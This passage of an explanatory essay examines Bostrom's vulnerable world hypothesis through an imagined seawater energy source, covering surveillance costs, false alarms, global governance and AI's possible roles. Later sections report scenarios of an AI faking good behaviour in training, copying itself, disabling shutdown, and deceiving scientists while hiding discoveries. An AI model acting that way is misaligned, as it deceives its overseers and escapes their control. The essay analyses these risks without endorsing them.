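The police would have to find and stop every attempt before the user finished. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred by any threat, which would be more than 8,000 people today. He believes that states could protect themselves against a considerable share of easily used weapons if they made full use of existing surveillance technology. He can even imagine a society surviving when a single person can destroy the world.

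Whether an attack could be prevented depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can tell them apart from innocent activity. All three could make an attack with this energy source hard to stop. Its peaceful uses would make it common, so preparing an attack might look much like repairing a boiler. If the last step took only a few minutes, the police might recognise it and still arrive too late.

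Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how intensive surveillance might become. The name comes from an eighteenth-century design for a prison whose inmates could never tell when a guard was watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off their tags only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

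Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of global economic output if the price were about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He offers $140 as a price the technology might fall to, and does not estimate what the system would cost today. At $140, he thinks it would plausibly pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

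Bostrom's paper claims only a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. It offers no judgement on the overall balance, so it does not simply recommend building the tag. He deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments might use it. Critics sometimes overlook this caution. The forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* described his plan as purporting to be a "one-size-fits-all antidote", and after a reader objected, its author conceded that the wording was sloppy. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, another reader had predicted that such a vivid example, with costs and benefits, would lead people to report it as a policy proposal.

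### Eight thousand false alarms a day

A system that watches everyone also makes mistakes about everyone. Suppose that each person has a one-in-a-million chance per day of setting off a false alarm. The daily total is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

If each of 8 billion wearers had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm on any given day, there would be about 2.9 million false alarms a year. Over a 70-year life, roughly one person in 40 would trigger at least one. Even this rate would require remarkably accurate software. If it judged each wearer's behaviour once a second, it could raise a false alarm only about once in 86 billion judgements.

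Suppose ten people a year try to use the source, and the software detects all of them. About one alarm in 290,000 would be real. An officer who examined 20 alarms a day for a 40-year career would probably never see a real one, and would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too.

Human review reduces the number of innocent people who face the police, but officers may also dismiss real alarms. If they dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms, 80 a day would remain. If they also dismissed 1 per cent of the real ones, the chance that at least one of the ten attackers got through would be nearly 10 per cent a year. Officers could miss fewer attackers by treating more cases as serious, but they would detain more innocent people.

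Bostrom expects that after easy nuclear weapons had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With ten plotters a year, that would allow 1,000 wrongful detentions. To stay within that limit, the officers would have to clear all but about one in 2,900 false alarms without releasing a single plotter.

False alarms would be much rarer if the police could wait for two independent signs of an attack. If each sign has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing falsely for a given person on a given day, both would do so only about three times a year in the whole world. But if each sign is also absent from 1 per cent of real attempts, police who required both would miss about 2 per cent. The approach works best against attacks that need long and distinctive preparation, but a source that is quick and easy to use would not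 require such preparation.

The software and the officers would also need a description of what an attack looks like. Thousands of people might then learn enough about the source to work out how to misuse it, which is the dilemma Szilard faced when he tried to warn his colleagues. No one could program the software to look for a method that nobody had thought of yet.

### When to build it

Bostrom argues that a government that waited for clear evidence of danger before building such a system might act too late, because surveillance on this scale would take many years to set up. The warning, he says, might come only hours or days before an attack, for example when a blogger explained how to misuse a newly published result. The argument is stronger for the energy source, because its first successful use could not serve as a warning.

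One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to turn the key. But he suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the danger of tyranny if it replaced a hasty one begun in a crisis. That is possible, but the careful system would also be available to any later government that wanted to misuse it.

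### Making every state take part

Even perfect policing in most countries would not be enough if someone could build the source in a country that did not monitor its citizens. In Bostrom's view, a state that refused to monitor them, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. Even if otherwise well governed, it would expose everyone else to destruction. Global governance would have to compel such states to take part.

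The difficulty grows with the number of states. Suppose that each of 200 countries has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its controls working for a decade, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent

An international body with its own inspectors could improve these odds by finding and repairing failures. It might grow out of treaties, or a single superpower might become strong enough to impose controls on everyone else. Bostrom notes that either would satisfy his argument, which doesn't require the controls to be imposed legitimately.

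Governments have a mixed record of cooperating against global dangers. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the agreement worked. But they spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, and decades of negotiation have produced only limited disarmament, although every side accepted that the danger was real. Bostrom points out that domestic opposition or a few reluctant countries can delay a treaty for decades, and that one government may change its mind while the others are still trying to persuade another.

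A ban on the energy source would be harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear weapons. Bostrom suggests that a world institution could keep some nuclear weapons in case a state secretly rebuilt its own. The institution could not keep the energy source for the same purpose, because using it would cause the disaster the ban was meant to prevent. It would need conventional forces strong enough to overcome even the most powerful state.

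Bostrom concludes that ubiquitous surveillance and effective global governance together would be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities. He says "most" because the remedies could increase the danger, for example by making leaders with such powers more inclined to take foolish risks.

### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

Robin Hanson, the economist who named the Great Filter, doubts that destruction is getting easier for small groups. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's paper, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs, computer hacking or any similar threat. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also cites Anders Sandberg, who examined an index of weapons'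 deadliness and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. The index rises ever faster until the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons are only as deadly per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that the danger is already rising steadily, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from a graph of explosive power up to 1944, and the energy source need not be a slight improvement on an existing weapon. Cost figures can also mislead because, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out, thieves do not pay to build the weapons they steal.

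Hanson also objects to designing institutions around extreme cases. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he worries that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more government against those that would justify less. Since Bostrom looks for neglected benefits of stronger governance, Hanson thinks others should look just as hard for neglected harms. He favours improving the quality of governance first, so that people could gain its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

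Critics most fear permanent tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely. Past totalitarian states had foreign rivals, which could defeat them in war or show their subjects that people lived better elsewhere, but a world government would have no rivals. Bostrom accepts much of this. He describes a world government as a single point of failure and says if a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow anyone to try a better system.

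The case for Bostrom's remedies depends heavily on how likely a black ball is. Suppose strict worldwide controls would cut the risk of destruction over a century from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but would carry a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who considers permanent tyranny half as bad as destruction would count a gain of 0.9 percentage points against a loss of 1, and would narrowly reject the controls. If the risk without controls were 10 per cent, the same person would easily accept them. Bostrom himself writes that the strength of the reason for his remedies is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. That probability is unknown for an energy source that nobody has discovered.

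Another objection is that the urn comparison makes disaster look inevitable unless invention stops, because people who keep drawing balls from an urn that contains a black one will eventually draw it. Bostrom does not claim this, but a reader discussing his paper worried that others would conclude it and support broader limits on science than the danger warrants. The reader proposed changing the comparison so that some white balls lighten the colour of those still in the urn, as medical advances have made it harder for a disease to become a pandemic.

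Each draw could then be safer than the last. If the risk per draw fell quickly enough, disaster would no longer be certain, however long invention continued. A dominant recipe for ruin would be the exception, because by definition no other invention would make it much safer.

### Changing the order of discovery

The revised urn supports a less coercive policy, which Bostrom calls differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because a defence does far more good if it arrives before the weapon than after it. Bostrom wants researchers to avoid work on biological weapons, think carefully before speeding up tools that make such work easier, and put more effort into technologies such as disease monitoring and the detection of secret weapons programmes.

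Researchers often say that if they don't make a discovery, someone else will. Bostrom answers that their work must at least affect the timing of the discovery, since otherwise it would be a waste of effort. Even a month's difference could matter if a weapon posed a serious risk every month until a defence was ready.

Applying the policy to the energy source would require knowing which research leads towards the source and which leads towards a defence, and the same nuclear or chemical knowledge might serve both. Bostrom also accepts that the policy does not solve cases where destruction keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances. In those cases, it could at most delay the discovery.

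Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a related approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which emphasises building protective technology faster. According to Nielsen, Buterin wants market incentives to favour such technology, but neither he nor Bostrom has worked out how to bring this about. Protection is often a public good, so companies have too little reason to supply it. For example, everyone benefits from a world without pandemics, including people who paid nothing towards it.

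Nielsen mentions new financial instruments and a tax on harmful side effects as possible answers. Suppose that each energy device sold added one chance in ten trillion of killing eight billion people. The expected toll would be 0.0008 deaths per device. If the government valued each life at $10 million, the tax would be $8,000 per device. This might encourage manufacturers to design safer devices, but nobody could measure such a small probability accurately enough to set the rate. A court could not collect damages after the event either.

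By 2026 Nielsen was arguing more specifically that markets supply safety well when an accident immediately harms customers and they can see its cause, as in aviation, but badly when the harm takes a long time to appear or falls on other people. The energy source would be an extreme case, since every customer could be satisfied with it until one of them used it to destroy the world.

### Surveillance that protects liberty

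In 2023 Nielsen asked whether someone could design surveillance that prevents catastrophes and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He called this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he meant very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He was partly encouraged by his impression that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency had done surprisingly little harm to individuals, given how much they knew, though he did not offer any of them as a model. Their restraint may depend on the laws and competitors around them, which a worldwide system might not have.

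Nielsen found more encouragement in how badly people have designed surveillance so far, because this leaves room for improvement. Most systems operate with little outside oversight or competition, and they seldom divide the work among groups with different interests, so these are obvious places to start. Bostrom suggests a similar approach, which he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to agree before the system operates, and each official would see only the information that a decision requires.

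The voting rule affects both the risk of corrupt control and the risk of rejecting a real alarm. Suppose that five independent bodies decide whether the police may act on an alarm. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a real alarm. If all five must agree, corrupt officials control the outcome one time in 100,000, but the system rejects nearly 5 per cent of real alarms. If three votes are enough, it rejects about one real alarm in 100,000, but the chance that corrupt officials control the outcome rises to nearly 1 per cent. Adding more bodies while still requiring a majority would improve both figures, provided that the bodies stayed independent and could decide before the attacker finished.

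In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that the protections should come from technology or the laws of nature wherever possible, because a system that relies on a trusted authority has a single point of failure. He gives two examples. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so a company could check a DNA order for dangerous sequences without reading the customer's design. Physical zero-knowledge proofs could let nuclear inspectors confirm a fact about a weapon without learning its secrets.

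Both techniques check for something narrow that inspectors already know how to recognise. Watching for misuse of the energy source would require a system to judge people's intentions from ordinary behaviour, and encryption would not make those judgements more accurate. Nielsen has not designed such a system. He leaves open how to define "beneficial" precisely and gives no procedure for handling false alarms or adding newly discovered threats. Asked whether surveillance can have humane values built in without relying on a trusted authority, he answers: "Not with current understanding." Even if mathematics could guarantee that nobody read innocent people's data, someone would still have to decide when to use force, and no one has shown how to provide a similar guarantee for that decision.

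## How the analogy is used in arguments about AI

In the thought experiment, somebody has to discover the energy source, and until now discovery has depended on human researchers. Writers on artificial intelligence ask what would change if machines did much of the research. They apply the thought experiment to AI in three ways: AI might help people find or carry out a recipe for ruin, it might itself be the dangerous invention, or it might supply the defense that the thought experiment assumes is missing. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the others.

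### AI as the discoverer

Nielsen's argument in *ASI existential risk* starts from the claim that anyone who understands nature deeply enough to do great good can also do great harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that people could have had the benefits without the danger. The energy source fits this claim because the same energy could heat homes or destroy the biosphere.

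Nielsen compares biological knowledge to a dial that people can turn either way, because researchers who learn to make a treatment less harmful usually also learn how to make it more harmful. He admits that the image does not fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction passing its threshold. He also accepts that logic alone cannot show whether deep understanding brings more good than harm, because the answer depends on what this universe contains.

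His next premise is that ASI would greatly speed up discovery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the fullest case for this. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total intellectual work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI does about as much of this work as people do, they expect a century of technological progress to take less than a decade.

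Suppose a century of research at today's pace had a 10 per cent chance of producing a recipe for ruin. If AI compressed the same research into ten years, the total chance would still be 10 per cent, but the yearly chance would rise from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. People would also have a tenth of the time to prepare. Nielsen's worse fear is that ASI might find recipes that people would never have found.

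Institutions would probably not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what this might mean by imagining the twentieth century running ten times faster. Only about 200 days pass between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations and believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

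They say the destructive technologies that might arrive in such a decade include engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and machines that build materials atom by atom. They expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly and stay high for many years.

One of their examples is a cheap energy source that does its damage without an attacker. If fusion power stations produced half as much energy as the sunlight reaching the Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to radiate 1.5 times as much heat it must become

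1.5^(1/4) ≈ 1.11

times as hot. The Earth radiates into space like a body at about 255 kelvin, which means a rise of at least 27 °C. Energy production would have to grow about 5,000-fold to reach that level. The scenario resembles Bostrom's example of severe global warming.

### Why aligning each system may not be enough

Most technical work on AI safety concerns alignment, which means making a system do what its developers and users intend and refuse requests they consider dangerous. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an ASI to design a pandemic virus and help release it. An aligned system would refuse, but he expects other people to build systems that would not, because armed forces, some open-source developers and people who value truth above caution would disagree about which requests a system should refuse. People can also remove safeguards from some systems after their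 release.

He argues that unrestricted systems are easier to build because understanding nature is a single, stable goal, and experiments show whether a system has achieved it. Which answers a system should refuse to give depends on a social agreement that keeps changing. He also thinks that ASI, like matches, will be safe only if people make large changes to the world around it.

The argument so far supports the conclusion that alignment is not enough, but Nielsen also claims that much alignment work increases the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. This made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, which helped set off a race to build ASI. Nielsen calls such work market-supplied safety because companies pay for it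 to meet customer demand, and he urges people to work on the kinds of safety that markets undersupply.

He compares the field to a swimmer with weak arms who takes up weightlifting. Stronger arms help at first, but a swimmer who keeps building muscle will eventually swim worse. In a June 2025 postscript, he wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction, or something as bad, more likely. He added that he desperately hoped he was wrong.

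This stronger claim needs more support than Nielsen gives it. Whether alignment work does net harm depends on how much it speeds up AI, how much it reduces the chance of losing control, and what would have happened without it. He estimates none of these. The history of ChatGPT makes it plausible that alignment methods attracted money and talent, but companies might have found another way to make chatbots popular.

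The argument also assumes that a recipe for ruin exists. If nature contains no cheap way to trigger the deuterium in seawater, even a superintelligence will not find one. Nielsen accepts that people are still reasoning with toy models, and compares this to the study of climate change in the early twentieth century, when the leading scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Researchers later settled that question with better models and many more measurements. Nielsen warns that ASI may be harder to predict, because by definition it could do things its makers could not foresee.

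### An AI that keeps dangerous secrets

An aligned ASI might recognise a dangerous discovery before anyone made it and decline to pursue it. People have sometimes foreseen such discoveries. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered fission, and biologists have warned about mirror bacteria that nobody has made. A system with much better foresight could follow a rule against developing technologies that human institutions cannot handle.

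Such a rule would apply only to systems trained to follow it. To stop everyone else, an aligned ASI or the organisation controlling it would need enough power to prevent dangerous research around the world. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected to Nielsen that alignment would be the goal in a world dominated by a single ASI. Nielsen replied that it would be only part of the goal, and that companies already had strong reasons to fund alignment work. He also thinks this work has probably brought forward the date when a single ASI might dominate, but made that outcome less likely overall.

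Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* describes the possible downsides of this protection. An ASI trying to maximise human welfare might hide a discovery that it expected to cause mass death, and might deceive scientists to make them less likely to find it themselves. Because people value making their own choices, the ASI might also let them believe that they were still in charge. The essay concludes that people would live like pets, and adds that people disagree deeply about which values such a system should serve.

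Many people might accept one permanent secret if it prevented the destruction of the biosphere, but they would find it harder to accept an ASI that hid large parts of physics or biology, including knowledge that could cure diseases. The ASI would also face Szilard's problem, because researchers might work out the secret from the subjects it refused to discuss.

Even people who expect a benevolent ASI cannot leave every problem for it to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a destructive technology might arrive before an AI able to manage it. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and better advice might not shorten that time much. Rival countries may also be more willing to agree on limits while none knows which will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest leaving some preparation until later, including most work on nanotechnology, which they expect to come late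 in the acceleration.

### Experiments, materials and practical skill

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera argues that knowing how to make a biological weapon does not mean being able to make one. She calculates that seven steps, each with an even chance of success, will all succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. AI helps a great deal with research and planning, she argues, but most of the remaining steps are physical and require hands-on experience.

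If AI raised the chance of success to 90 per cent for three of the seven steps, the whole chain would succeed about 4.6 per cent of the time:

0.9³ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.046

That is nearly six times the original figure, though still low. If AI raised all seven steps to 90 per cent, the chain would succeed almost half the time. The protection therefore depends on how many steps remain difficult, and an easy energy source would have few such steps.

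The best evidence on practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no experience of laboratory biology. Seventy-six could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading large language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

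Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

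The trial shows that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It provides weaker evidence that the models did not help, because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether novices could obtain them.

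Predicting what newer models could do requires understanding why these ones helped so little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A more accurate model could give better advice even if it could not teach manual skill.

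Nobody seems to have published a newer randomised laboratory trial. AI makes a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study covering eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices using only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a 322-question test about troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, and novices with AI scored 28 per cent. The latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, so the novices were evidently not getting all the help the models could have given.

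AI may also reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers by controlling laboratory robots. On the tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combine biology and software, leading models match or exceed human experts. One model also wrote and ran a procedure that used a robot to assemble DNA. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. These results weaken the claim that AI can only give advice, but they do not show that someone without a laboratory could do the same.

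Few people seem to have both the motive and the skill for mass murder. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worries that AI will change this by giving intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". In the simple model of how many people would use the energy source, AI would raise *N*, the number able to use it. If each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, raising *N* from 1,000 to one million would raise the yearly risk from 0.01 per cent to about 10 per cent.

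Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI system has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

These studies cannot show how likely AI is to discover an unknown energy source. The laboratory trial tested whether novices could carry out procedures that experts already knew. The computer-based tests are similarly limited because examiners cannot easily write a question about a discovery nobody has made. A high score shows that a model has mastered existing knowledge, but not that it will find a new trigger or that one exists, and a low score would not rule out a later discovery.

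The need for experiments could still slow the search. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and simulation most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as high-energy particle physics, least. If finding the energy source required a new collider, there might be years of warning. But finding a source made from common materials might require only cheap experiments or a good enough simulation. Experimental delays could therefore offer the least protection against some of the recipes that would be easiest to use.

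### AI as the dangerous invention

AI might also cause a catastrophe without giving anyone a new weapon. In the usual account, developers build an ASI with goals of its own, it gains power to achieve them, and people lose control. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how this could begin with a system that behaves well during training because it expects more freedom later. By the time people discovered the deception, the system might have copied itself and disabled the means of shutting it down. They cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that an inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

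That survey shows that concern is common in the field, but not that the estimates are accurate. Researchers had no past cases of ASI to learn from, and physicists' views on atomic energy in the 1930s show how wrong experts can be.

Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of his broader argument. In his view, ASI is itself a kind of recipe for ruin, and the underlying danger is the same whether people or machines use its power. He thinks focusing on rogue machines leads some people to dismiss the whole danger, because they find it hard to believe that a technology could escape human control.

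An AI takeover might not need any new destructive technology. Companies and governments might gradually put AI in charge of power grids, factories, transport and large numbers of ordinary robots. If those systems acted together, they could cut people off from food, water and electricity. Blocking every new recipe for ruin would not prevent this, because the danger would come from how much control people had handed over. The energy-source scenario has no real equivalent, since an energy source has no aims and does nothing until someone uses it.

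The comparison also fails on the first of the five conditions, that the source must be able to wreck the biosphere. Physicists can calculate how much energy seawater holds, but nobody can do the same for ASI's power, which would depend on what there is in nature for it to discover and on which machines people let it control.

ASI must also be discoverable. No one has built it, but AI companies are openly trying to, while nobody is known to be searching for an energy source that could destroy the world. Most possible inventions will never be found, but this is less reassuring for ASI because companies are deliberately pursuing it.

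The analogy is weakest on cost. Training a leading AI system takes many thousands of advanced chips, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his postscript, Nielsen accepts that the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive and in that sense will not be a recipe for ruin, but he expects cheaper versions to follow.

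How soon they follow depends partly on better methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. If the first ASI cost $10 billion to train and only this trend affected the price, the cost would fall to $10,000, the budget of Nielsen's teenager, after

log₃(10,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 12.6 years

Falling chip prices would shorten this time, and slower research would lengthen it. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue that long or apply to ASI at all.

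Most users would not have to train a system themselves, because developers of open models publish the trained system's files and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best available. In Clancy's model of how attackers lag behind defenders, a 20-year delay gave defenders 2.7 capabilities for every one available to attackers. With a four-month delay and the same 5 per cent growth, defenders would have only about 2 per cent more capabilities than attackers. Even if technology advanced ten times as fast, their advantage would be about 18 per cent.

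The calculation applies only if small groups can use every new capability as soon as they have the AI model. They might still lack laboratories, money and skilled staff, as the biology trial suggests.

Developers also tend to judge a new model by comparing it with those already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the company Reflection tested whether its model Beam helped novices plan a biological weapon more than the open model Kimi K3 did. The participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work. This comparison measures how much danger one release adds. But if each new model is only slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last, every release could pass the test even though together they increase the danger a lot.

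One person can already use an AI model that took a large company to train. An ASI that cost $10 billion might also find an energy source that anyone could build for $10,000, so the high price of AI offers no lasting protection if its discoveries leak.

Before anyone builds it, ASI may be easier to control than the energy source. Advanced chips are scarce and hard to hide in large numbers, so governments could monitor them somewhat as they monitor bomb-grade uranium. They could not do the same for an energy source made from seawater or household materials. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They recognise that a halt would be harder to enforce if training needed fewer chips.

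### AI as the defence

Unlike the energy source, AI could also help people protect themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse want society to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as systems that track new pathogens, ultraviolet lamps for indoor spaces and better protective equipment. They also expect AI to help rivals reach agreements. An AI negotiator could examine two countries' secrets, work out a deal and retain only the terms of the deal.

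Governments and companies have started to pay for such work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The funding shows that some companies take the danger seriously, but it does not yet show that the defences will work.

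AI might also make preventive policing less intrusive. Barnett and Scher suggest that AI systems could do the monitoring and then have their memories wiped, so that no official would see innocent people's data. A worldwide surveillance system would raise thousands of false alarms a day, and AI could examine each one without a human officer watching the feed. The AI would still have to tell an attack from an ordinary repair, and people would have to trust whoever controlled it.

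Barnett and Scher are nevertheless pessimistic about defensive acceleration, the policy of developing protective technology faster. They argue that once advanced AI spreads to terrorists, some of whom no threat will deter, defenders would have to block every weapon capable of mass destruction and have each defence ready in time. If there were ten such weapons and a 95 per cent chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of being protected against all of them would be

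0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

They expect some technologies, particularly biological weapons, to remain much easier to use than to defend against.

This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but it does not show that defence is hopeless. The chances may not be independent, since one defence can cover several weapons. Partial protection could also save many lives in a survivable attack. Barnett and Scher accept that tight controls on the supply of dangerous materials could make the policy more workable, though they think this would need much more government involvement. They prefer an international halt to the most advanced AI development until researchers can show that continuing is safe. They admit that a halt could last decades, delay AI's benefits and be difficult to enforce.

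An ASI might do no better than human engineers at containing an energy source that acted everywhere at once, so it would have to help before anyone triggered the source. Halting AI would remove one route to discovering the source, but human physicists could still find it.

Nielsen wants ASI to increase what he calls the supply of safety, but he does not know how to do this. His preferred approach is to make the surroundings safer, as people did with fire. That has historically cost far more and taken far longer than making a single product safe. He also expects the work never to be finished, because even if machines replaced humanity, they would face risks from what their own successors might build.
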